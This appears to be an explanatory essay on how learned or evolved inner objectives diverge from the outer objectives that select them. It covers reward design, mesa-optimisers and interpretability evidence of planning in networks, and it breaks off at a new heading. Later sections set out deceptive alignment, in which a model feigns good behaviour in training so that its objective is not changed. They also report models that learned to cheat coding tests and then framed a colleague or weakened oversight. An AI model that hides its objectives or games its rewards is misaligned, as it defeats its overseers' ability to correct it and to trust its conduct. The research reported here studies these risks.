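*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested the idea on a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm only when they are in the same square. It learns what usually follows each action and can plan any number of steps ahead, but it does not remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

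The best inner reward they found was

0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/*c*)

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing from the second term, while an action last taken ten steps ago earns 0.89. The average results over 200,000 steps were:

| Agent | Worms eaten per step | Steps per worm |
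|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best inner reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded agent, which tracks where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Once it finds a worm, it infers from its records that the same place is a good source of food, so it keeps going back. But the next worm is always somewhere else and stays there until the bird eats it. In a version of the experiment that Singh and colleagues ran, this agent ate about one worm on average in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. Rewarding neglected actions makes the bird visit all the corridors in turn, which partly makes up for its lack of memory.

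Rewards can also compensate for an agent's faulty model of the world. In another grid, the bird could not tell two squares of a dark room apart. When rewarded only for eating, it repeatedly entered and left the room on the same side and ate 0.0138 worms per step. A reward that penalised places where its predictions had been wrong led it to walk round the room, and it ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the best rate of 0.0903 for an agent that avoids the room. Sorg and colleagues found that this reward also helped in a grid where a strong wind, not darkness, made the bird's model wrong. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step there, compared with 0.0335 under the eating-only reward.

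### Looking further ahead

Sorg and colleagues tested how the benefit depends on the agent's limits by letting the bird see the worm but restricting how many steps ahead it could plan. If the bird is rewarded only for eating and the worm is beyond that range, every plan has the same expected reward, so the bird chooses at random. Adding a reward for neglected actions makes it search systematically until the worm comes within range. In some cases, the added reward helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

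The benefit vanished once the bird could look eight steps ahead. The longest trip between two worms takes six moves, and eating and receiving the reward take one step each. A bird that looks eight steps ahead can therefore always find a plan that ends in a meal, so the eating-only reward leads to the best behaviour. The benefit was also zero for a bird that could not plan at all, because it acted at random whatever its reward.

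These experiments showed that changing the reward improved the designers' score for several agents with fixed limits. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that a different reward would often help even after designers had chosen the best settings for a limited agent. They could not test this directly because finding the best settings is usually impractical. They also conjectured that a different reward would not help an agent with no limits, which is almost true by definition if "no limits" means that designers can choose any behaviour for the agent. They expected the benefit to peak at intermediate levels of limitation elsewhere, as it had in the planning experiment, but that experiment is only one example.

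### Why selection favours a taste for food

Economists have similarly asked why people want food and not just descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show in *Information, evolution and utility* that wanting only descendants would do strictly better if people fully understood how the world works. Wanting food is useful because people systematically misjudge the consequences of eating.

Better beliefs would also correct those mistakes, but they are harder to evolve. A small genetic change could make people like carrots slightly more, but inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would require a far more complicated one. Meals also provide much more frequent feedback than descendants do, and Samuelson and Swinkels cite the economist Arthur Robson's argument that people have too few descendants to learn from.

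In their model, an animal can eat a risky food or leave it. It will survive to reproduce with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it does not. It estimates both probabilities and adds a bonus *y* for the pleasure of eating, measured as a fraction of the value of reproducing. It eats if its estimate of *p*, plus *y*, is greater than its estimate of *q*. If *δ* is the estimated value of *p* − *q*, the best bonus satisfies

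E[*p* − *q* | *δ* = −*y*] = 0

In words, the animal should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average.

Suppose *q* is always one-third, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. The animal knows *p* exactly, and all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally common. When *δ* is zero or negative, the true difference averages 1/6 + *δ*/2. This is zero when *δ* is −1/3, so the best bonus is 1/3. The bonus raises the animal's chance of reproducing from 50% to 52.5%.

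Only close decisions matter for the size of the bonus, because a small change in *y* does not affect other decisions. An animal that overestimates the value of food on average can therefore still benefit from liking food more, if it underestimates that value in close decisions. An action can be valuable without being pleasant in itself if the animal already understands that the action leads to something it likes.

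The model can also explain why food is harder to resist when it is in front of us. Suppose our ancestors could judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well but were poor at judging the risk of famine. They would then do better if their beliefs strongly influenced whether they hunted but had less influence on whether they ate food they already had. Discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten would have this effect. A person who feels this discomfort may eat the cashews on the table but wish someone had left them in the pantry.

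### Why satisfaction adapts

In 2007 the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker proposed a reason why the satisfaction from a gain fades. They assumed that happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and that people cannot detect very small differences in it. A fixed scale would then waste most of its range on outcomes that are currently impossible.

For example, suppose happiness runs from 0 to 10 and a person notices only differences of at least one point. If the scale covers every possible daily harvest from 0 to 1,000 nuts, one point represents 100 nuts, and a person choosing between places that yield 420 and 480 nuts would not notice the difference. If the scale instead covers the 400 to 500 nuts that are currently realistic, one point represents 10 nuts, and the better place feels six points better. When harvests improve, the scale has to move up, so a harvest that once felt excellent becomes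 ordinary. Other people's harvests also help set the scale, because they show what is possible.

Psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how much satisfaction a choice will bring. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that this error may be useful. If people correctly expected their satisfaction to adapt, that expectation could distort how they weigh the present against the future. The gap between expected and actual satisfaction reduces this distortion.

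All three models show that selection could favour preferences that look irrational, given certain limits on what people can know or feel. They do not show that human preferences actually evolved for these reasons.

### Biased learners that score higher

Selection can also favour a bias in how an individual learns from rewards. People in learning experiments often give more weight to outcomes that are better than expected than to outcomes that are worse. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2024) simulated the evolution of this *positivity bias*. Agents repeatedly chose between two options that rewarded them with different probabilities. They had one learning rate for outcomes that were better than expected and another for outcomes that were worse. In each generation of 1,000 agents, the least accurate 5% left no descendants and the most accurate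 5% left two each.

When the options gave a reward 25% and 75% of the time, a positivity bias evolved in every run, whatever the agents' starting values. It also evolved in every run in the other stable environments, except the one with the highest reward rates (45% and 95%), where 64% of runs produced the opposite bias.

Hoxha and colleagues explain the exception by the value of learning more from rare outcomes. If an option pays one point with probability *p*, an agent that keeps choosing it will on average come to value it at

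*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

where *a* is the learning rate for good surprises and *b* the rate for bad ones. If the rates are equal, this is just *p*. With *a* at 0.4 and *b* at 0.1, options that pay off 5% and 55% of the time seem to be worth 0.17 and 0.83. The agent overestimates both, but the gap between them grows from 0.50 to 0.66, which makes the better option easier to identify. With options of 45% and 95%, the same bias shrinks the gap to 0.22.

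This calculation does not explain why the bias evolved with options of 25% and 75%, where the bias would also shrink the gap. It probably helped there by keeping agents from abandoning a good option after a little bad luck. In either case, the agents with less accurate estimates earned more. A separate tendency to repeat choices regardless of their results evolved much less reliably.

### When goals and learning evolve together

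Singh and colleagues searched for rewards directly, but Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let goals evolve in a simulated world where nobody specified a reward and the only feedback was survival and reproduction. Each agent inherited one neural network that selected its actions and another that scored how good its situation was. The second network stayed fixed throughout the agent's life, while learning changed the first so that the agent reached situations the second scored highly.

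Populations that combined learning with evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than those with only one of the two. Ackley and Littman then let one successful population continue far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

They link its long survival to the *Baldwin effect*, in which learning guides evolution. If agents that learn a useful behaviour survive, genes that make it easier to learn will spread, and the behaviour may become inborn. They link the extinction to *shielding*, in which one part of an agent compensates for faults in another, so selection does not remove the genes that cause those faults.

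For example, suppose one genotype finds food on 60% of attempts at birth and another on 40%. Without learning, the first has a 50% advantage. If learning raises both to about 90%, leaving a difference of 0.1%, then in a population of a few hundred, chance will affect the genes more than selection does. The worse genotype can then become common, and the population will depend on learning to correct for it. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found a similar effect in a later simulation, where learning kept the population alive but hid poorly adapted agents from selection.

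A harmful goal can spread in the same way. If animals are born with a strong tendency to flee from predators, a mutation that makes predators seem attractive may do little harm at first. It becomes dangerous if the animals live long enough to learn from that false reward. An evolved inner objective may therefore be useful, or it may be a fault that selection has not yet removed.

A useful goal may not stay useful. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that when many agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on what the others do. The best reward function therefore keeps changing, like the moving optimum in the previous section.

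### Rewards that developers add

Developers often add rewards to help an agent learn, which they call *reward shaping*. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a form that does not change which policies are best. The developer gives each state *s* a value *φ*(*s*), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

*γφ*(*s*′) − *φ*(*s*)

Here *γ* is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. If *γ* is 1, the extra rewards along a path add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so an agent that returns to its starting point gains no extra reward overall.

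*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) shows what can happen without this protection. In a standard task called Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first climb the opposite slope to build up speed. It loses one point per step until it reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. When the researchers added a reward for distance from the bottom of the valley, the car explored more at first, but it eventually learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the episode and stopped the extra rewards.

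Turning the same distance into a potential removed this incentive but did not help the car learn, possibly because the car lost the extra reward each time it rolled back. The car did learn with a potential based on the greatest distance it had reached so far in training. This potential never falls, so the car loses no extra reward when it rolls back. The potential also has an upper limit, because the track has a fixed width. Lidayan and colleagues prove that extra rewards with these two properties eventually stop affecting which policy is best, apart from an arbitrarily small loss.

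Singh and colleagues argue that a reward that preserves the best policy may be of little help to an agent that cannot reach that policy. The car had to discover one good route, so a temporary bonus was enough. The forager without a memory has to search again after every meal, so it needs a lifelong reward for exploration. Whether an added reward should change the agent's optimum therefore depends on whether the agent's limitation is temporary.

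Language models can now search for reward functions automatically. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the results. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped. High scores did not guarantee good behaviour. Nine of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the two people who rated them judged all nine unnatural. A simulated robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one moment pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force.

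For the humanoid, the main fault was in the outer objective. Policies that the researchers wrote by hand earned similar scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A better search for inner rewards would not have fixed this, because the search would still have favoured whatever the benchmark rewarded.

### A training loss that ignores the costs

An objective that differs from the developer's can also help when a model only makes predictions. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They compared the usual approach, which builds this ratio into the training loss, with ordinary training followed by a formula that adjusts the finished model's predictions for it.

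The model that had never trained on the weighted loss did better on it, with an average loss of 0.749 compared with 0.805 for the model that had. Ordinary training also gave a lower average loss in six other comparisons, which covered other conditions and types of image. The effect on the final classifications was smaller, with no average difference in two of the seven cases.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by what the weighted loss encourages a model to learn. If the true probability of pneumonia is *q*, the prediction that minimises the weighted loss is

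99*q* ÷ (99*q* + 1 − *q*)

Under the weighted loss, the model's best prediction is 92% when *q* is 10% and 99% when *q* is 50%. It would gain little by learning to tell these two patients apart, although the difference matters to a doctor. Under the ordinary loss, its predictions should be 10% and 50%, so it would gain more by learning the difference. The ordinary loss might lose this advantage on very easy tasks, because the weighted loss gives a stronger incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme.

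### When the limitation disappears

An inner reward that makes up for a limitation can become harmful when the limitation goes away. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, the best bonus for eating was 1/3 because the animal knew nothing about the danger of going hungry. If it learned the true value of *q* but kept the bonus, it would eat whenever *p* + 1/3 was greater than 1/3, which is practically always. Its chances of reproducing would be:

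| What the animal knows about *q* | No bonus for eating | Bonus of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 52.5% |
| The exact value | 55.6% | 50% |

With the bonus, better information makes the animal worse off, and an upgrade could do the same to an artificial agent. In the planning experiment, no inner reward could beat the eating-only reward once the bird planned eight steps ahead, so any reward that still drew it away from the worm would lower its score. Developers who improve an agent's memory or planning may therefore need to choose its reward again.

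An individual can also score well on the outer objective and poorly on the inner one, or the reverse. The car that avoids the flag collects a high total reward in training but gets the worst possible score on the real task. An animal whose satisfaction adapts may make the best available choice every day and leave as many offspring as it can, yet feel no more satisfied than before. Its lack of satisfaction would not be evidence that selection had failed.

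## Check whether the system has become an optimiser with its own objective

In the experiments with simulated birds, designers built a planner and then searched for the reward it should follow. Training can also produce the learner or planner itself. A developer then has to check what that learner or planner optimises, because its objective may differ from the outer objective. The individual here is a single trained model, and the measure of optimality is its expected score on the outer objective.

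### Three kinds of learned optimiser

Researchers use the term "learned optimiser" for three different things:

- A *learned update rule* trains other networks. People wrote the rule for gradient descent, but developers can also train a rule, or its settings, to make other networks improve quickly.
- An *in-context learner* adapts to the examples it reads while its weights stay the same. A language model does this when it picks up a pattern from three examples in a prompt.
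- A *mesa-optimiser* searches over possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimiser". It defines an optimiser by its internal workings rather than its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser, because people searched for a good design and the cap itself does no searching.

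An update rule lowers whatever loss its users supply, and an in-context learner may only be predicting. Evidence that a model learns well is therefore not evidence that it has its own objective.

### How training can produce a near-ideal learner

Suppose a developer trains a network on many short episodes, each with a new biased coin. The coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network receives the flips so far and outputs a probability that the next one will be heads. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual result.

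Consider all the episodes in which the first flip was heads. The chance of one head is 1/2 on average, and the chance of two heads in a row is 1/3 (the average of *p*² over all coins). So in these episodes the second flip is heads two-thirds of the time, and the prediction with the lowest average loss is 2/3. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the same reasoning gives

(*h* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the same answer. Nobody has to program the rule into the network, because any other prediction has a higher average loss.

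| Flips seen | Share of heads so far | Best prediction for the next flip |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| 1 head | 100% | 67% |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 75% | 67% |
| 15 heads, 5 tails | 75% | 73% |

The argument has three conditions. First, training has to converge, since a half-trained network may still be far from the best prediction. Second, the network needs enough capacity to remember how many heads and tails it has seen. In an episode of 20 flips, it may have to predict after any of 210 combinations of these counts. Third, later coins have to come from the same distribution as the training coins. For example, after three heads in a row, the network gives heads a probability of 80%. If every later coin is fair, its average loss on the next flip is 0.92, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50%.

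Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. They trained the networks on 10 prediction tasks and 4 tasks in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. For all 14, they could calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour, which gets the best average score given the distribution of tasks. The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from this optimum, and networks with different random starting weights converged on it.

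The researchers also learned a mapping between each network's memory and the running totals that an ideal Bayesian agent would keep. The mapping worked well in most cases, but the two sets of internal states often matched no better for trained networks than for untrained ones. The evidence about behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence about mechanism. The researchers found near-ideal learning, but they did not test whether the networks searched over plans or had an objective separate from the training score.

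*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that even a Bayes-optimal agent considers only its average return and acts in unfamiliar situations as if it knew the odds. If developers want an agent that becomes cautious when it lacks knowledge, they have to change the training.

### Short-horizon bias

Training an update rule takes a lot of compute, because testing each version means using it to train a network. Developers therefore usually test on short runs. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that short runs favour greedy rules, which make quick gains but reduce later progress.

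For example, suppose a network with two weights has the loss *x*²/2 + *y*²/200, with *x* starting at 1 and *y* at 20. The loss is steep in *x* and shallow in *y*, and the measured slope in *x* includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The size of each step is the measured slope multiplied by a learning rate. A greedy rule sets the learning rate to minimise the expected loss after the next step. A patient rule keeps the rate at 1 for 200 steps and then lowers it over 50 more.

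| | Greedy rule | Patient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss after 10 steps | 1.96 | 2.14 |
| Expected loss after 250 steps | 1.4 | 0.04 |

With a high learning rate, noise keeps pushing *x* around. The greedy rule cuts the rate almost immediately, which steadies *x* but means *y* approaches zero only slowly. Anyone who compared the rules after ten steps would choose the wrong one.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,000 weights and 250 steps. The final loss was 63.86 with greedy settings and 4.25 with settings chosen for the whole run. They then tuned learning-rate schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned on 100-step runs gave a training loss more than 1,000 times as high as the schedule tuned on 20,000-step runs, although classification errors differed less drastically.

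The bias occurs only when there are both noise and directions of unequal steepness. When either was missing, the greedy choice was also best in the long run. The size of the bias varies in practice. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) reports that tuning over the full run helped substantially on some simple datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

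Wu and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and momentum (a setting that carries part of each step into the next). They expect the same bias in fully learned update rules, which can encode a falling learning rate. Such a rule searches over another network's weights to reduce a loss that its users supply, and the experiments give no sign that it has an objective of its own. The greedy rule does well on its outer objective, the loss after a short run, so training it more thoroughly on short runs could make the long-run result worse.

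### When training favours internal search

Hubinger and colleagues asked which tasks and training methods would produce a mesa-optimiser. Tic-tac-toe would not produce one, because a few fixed rules are enough for perfect play. Most chess positions are new, so it helps to work out a good move during play.

They illustrate the difference with a simple model that measures search in bits. Each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend across *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It costs *f*(*x*) bits to build a model that can supply *x* bits of search itself in every situation. The total search applied to each situation is then

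(*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

If, for example, *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², the best values are:

| Situations | Best *x* | Bits per situation at the best *x* | Bits per situation without internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Internal search contributes little with 10 situations but supplies all the optimisation with 1,000. This result depends largely on the assumption that no two situations share a policy. If one rule of thumb works in hundreds of situations, training can use its bits to specify that rule, and the case for internal search is weaker.

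A bias towards simple solutions also favours search, because a short program that solves any maze can take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. Large models with memory are more likely to learn search too, because they can store intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues add that predicting people may require a model of how people plan, which the network could reuse for its own planning.

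Narrow tasks and penalties on computing time make training less likely to produce an optimiser. A search procedure that developers build in by hand also reduces the need for a learned one. Gradient descent has to reach a search procedure through small improvements, but half a search procedure may be useless, so training can get stuck for the same reason that a population gets stuck at a fitness valley.

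### Why the inner objective need only match in training

If a model does search by an internal criterion, two selections take place, one inside the other. Training picks the weights *θ* whose policy *π* scores best on the outer objective:

*θ*\* = arg max E[*O*_outer(*π*_θ)]

The model picks the policy that scores best on its inner objective:

*π*_θ = arg max E[*O*_inner(*π* | *θ*)]

The first formula contains the model's policy but not its inner objective, so all inner objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score. In CoinRun, "move right" and "get the coin" scored the same for this reason.

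Hubinger and colleagues call a model *pseudo-aligned* if its objective fits the outer one on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. This can happen in at least three ways, which a cleaning robot can illustrate:

- In *proxy alignment*, the robot pursues something that went along with the outer objective in training. For example, a robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors until it finds the soil in a potted plant.
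- In *approximate alignment*, the robot can represent the outer objective only roughly. Suppose the reward depends on the exact amount of dust but the robot's internal score merely classes each room as clean or dirty. It will then stop as soon as a room passes.
- In *suboptimality alignment*, a mistake makes a misaligned robot behave well. A robot that aims to minimise the amount of matter in existence will clean if it wrongly predicts that cleaning destroys dirt. Better knowledge would make it stop.

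In the last case, as with the taste for food in the previous section, knowing more lowers the system's score on the outer objective.

### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a misaligned model behaves well in training because it is competent. The model predicts that bad behaviour would lead training to change its objective, so it behaves as training requires until that threat has passed.

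Their example is an agent on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are two training episodes and then three without any updates. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three. An agent that knows all this does better by its own objective if it waits until training ends before going to B.

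The argument requires three things:

1. The model's objective covers what happens after future updates. If the agent cared only about the current episode, it would go to B immediately and training would correct it.
2. The model knows, at least roughly, what training rewards and that training selects for it.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to end.

Hubinger and colleagues think such an objective could then become fixed. Once the agent always goes to A in training, its behaviour earns full reward, so the updates do little to change its objective. They also argue that a model that meets these conditions is more likely to be deceptive than truly aligned, because many more objectives match the outer objective in training than match it everywhere.

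That last step treats training as a random draw from the possible objectives. But training has biases, and nobody knows whether they favour the intended objective or a different one. The argument also depends on a model that searches having a coherent objective, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

### Does a model come to want reward?

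In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner argues that reward in reinforcement learning only strengthens whatever computations led to it. Turner disputes the common view that a well-trained agent has reward as its goal.

The REINFORCE algorithm described earlier makes the point concrete. After each episode, it changes the weights by an amount proportional to

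(reward − average reward) × slope of log(probability of the actions taken)

Reward multiplies the updates training makes to actions the agent has taken. Suppose an agent earns one point for solving each maze, and a hidden switch would add a million points to its score. If the agent never presses the switch in training, no update makes pressing it more likely. An agent with reward as its goal would look for such a switch, whereas one with strengthened maze-solving habits might walk past it.

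Turner's view does not refute deceptive alignment, because Hubinger and colleagues do not assume that the model values reward, only that it earns reward as a means to something else. But the view casts some doubt on the first of their three conditions. If every update rewards only the current episode, it is unclear what would have strengthened a concern for later ones. Hubinger and colleagues think such a concern is most plausible where the task requires planning across episodes.

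Even if the view is right, a model may still pursue reward. If a model reasons about how its grader works and this earns more points, training strengthens that reasoning too. Neither argument can establish how often this happens, which depends on the particular training run.

### Search inside game-playing networks

The best evidence that training can produce internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in planner or model of the game.

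They first trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes could decode the route the agent would later take and the direction in which it would push each box. The decoded routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network often replaced it with another, and its plans improved when the researchers made it wait before moving.

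The researchers then changed the internal plan so that it followed the longer of two routes. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the agent walked the longer way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the longer way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in only 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts. The plans therefore helped to cause the behaviour. This is strong evidence of search, but the experiments did not test whether the network had a stable objective.

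Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Certain groups of units hold a map of the board, where activity on a square means "push the box this way from here". The network's weights extend these paths square by square. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it. Where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the stored activity of these path units lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the other units. Part of the gap arose because there were more path units, but erasing only as many path units as there were other units still lowered the share by 41.3 points.

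The network's internal values also differ from its training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the strength of a path does not reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects first, and the researchers used this fact to make it take the longer one.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. This is reasonable if the path activity counts as an objective, since the network uses it to compare paths. But the same activity also stores the plan, so it is not a separate goal that the network could apply to new problems. The study shows that, in one game, the network searches by an internal criterion that differs harmlessly from the reward, but not that it has an objective that would persist if the task changed.

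In chess, *look-ahead* means that a network represents later moves when it chooses the next one. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported it in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), which studied the part of the engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, without the engine's usual search program. They replaced the network's internal activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. Replacing it on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how it does so varies greatly with the position. Together these results suggest a limited form of search, but they provide little evidence about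 whether the network has its own objective.

Look-ahead does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela's network would choose at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final output did not. Almost half of these ended in checkmate. The look-ahead mechanism was working in these positions, but the later layers shifted towards safer moves. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safer moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

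These were real failures on the outer objective, because the training target would have put nearly all its weight on the right move. The network's separate estimate of who would win also favoured that move in 97% of cases. So the study confirms that the network looks ahead, but it counts against the idea that one stable objective controls the network, because rules of thumb that usually help overrode the look-ahead calculation.

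### Planning ahead in language models

Some language models choose a later word before they reach it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to continue a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line.

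Other models store similar information without using it in the same way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme unusually well. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. It had almost no effect in the other models, which kept using information from the last word of the first line. The probe results alone would have suggested that they all planned at the line break.

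Researchers also disagree about whether a model that chooses a rhyme early then chooses words that lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts a model as planning only if it both represents the target in advance and chooses words that lead up to it, and reports evidence of such planning in 23 open-weight models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds only the advance representation in the Qwen-3 family. Changing the rhyme features in the larger models changed the final word and the words before it. But when the researchers gave a model those earlier words without the changed features, it usually returned to the original rhyme, so the words did little to lead up to the new one.

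The rhyme studies show that some models represent a future word and use it. Representing two candidate words, as Haiku does, is at most a small step towards search, and none of the studies shows an objective that lasts beyond the poem. Many current models also write plans in a readable chain of thought, but Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether such models internally optimise for a goal.

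### Optimisation in a prompt, or a bag of heuristics?

In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can carry out gradient descent inside a single prompt. For example, suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks what goes with 3. If a model predicts *y* = *wx* and starts with *w* at 0, the slope of half the summed squared error is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. One step with a learning rate of 0.2 moves *w* to 2, so the prediction is 6.

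A simplified attention layer can get the same answer without storing *w*, by doing the same calculation in a different order. It multiplies each known *y* by the product of its *x* and the new *x*, adds the results to get 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and then multiplies the total by 0.2.

This is optimisation in a clear mathematical sense, but it minimises the error on the examples in the prompt. As Taufeeque and colleagues note, it is not agentic behaviour. It does not search over plans, and it has no objective that carries over to the next prompt.

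Correct answers can also come from less orderly mechanisms. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with what they called a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers, and their many weak effects combine to produce the answer. For 47 + 36, for example, one neuron might raise the probability of answers in the eighties and another that of answers ending in 3. The model can then output 83 without a general procedure for addition. This finding is not evidence of search or an objective, and it is a reason to be cautious about inferring an algorithm from good results.

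### Models that learned to exploit coding tests

In a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models that learned to cheat on programming tests also misbehaved elsewhere. A new objective could explain this result, but so could a general shift in behaviour without any search or stable goal. The study measured what the models did and wrote, so on its own it does not establish that they were searching or had a stable goal.

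Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They told the models about the cheats either in the prompt or by training them further on about 70,000 invented documents. They then rewarded the models for passing programming tests that were open to cheating.

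All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats. When only the documents described them, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One Olmo model with 7 billion parameters framed a colleague in 65% of cases on one test but misbehaved only about 2.4% of the time on average across the other five, which gave it an overall average of 12.8%. A second run of the same model framed the colleague in 39% of cases. Some models in these experiments also acted in ways that would have weakened human oversight.

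Some of the misbehaviour may have had causes other than cheating. In two of the four models, the invented documents alone raised the rate of misbehaviour before the models were rewarded for cheating. This had not happened in Anthropic's study. The 7-billion-parameter model also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour in a comparison run where cheating was impossible. A model with one stable hidden objective should behave more consistently than this across tests and repeated runs. The results fit better with a collection of learned tendencies that vary in strength with the model, the training text and the situation.

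## Apply the checks to human reproduction

Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, yet many people use contraception to have fewer children than they could. Some researchers treat this as a warning about AI, because it seems to show that a process that rewards one thing can produce minds that want other things. Whether the warning is sound depends partly on whether people who limit their families fall short of an individual optimum and, if so, why.

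The individual is one person living today, and the measure is that person's expected number of descendants. The feasible options are whatever that person could do if everyone else kept behaving as they do now.

### Do small families lower reproductive success?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on risks from advanced AI, published *A lot of people want kids* online to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that sperm banks pay donors, whereas men who wanted as many offspring as possible would pay the banks. Donating takes a man little effort and could add several children to his total. A man who could donate and doesn't therefore has fewer offspring than would be optimal, even if he raises a large family. Donating is still best for an individual man while few others do it, although demand would run out if every man donated.

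A small family could still be optimal if well-supported children went on to have more children themselves. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*. They followed 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, along with their descendants. In this population, at least, people with fewer children had descendants with better social and economic positions, but they did not have more descendants in the long run.

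### Which check explains the shortfall?

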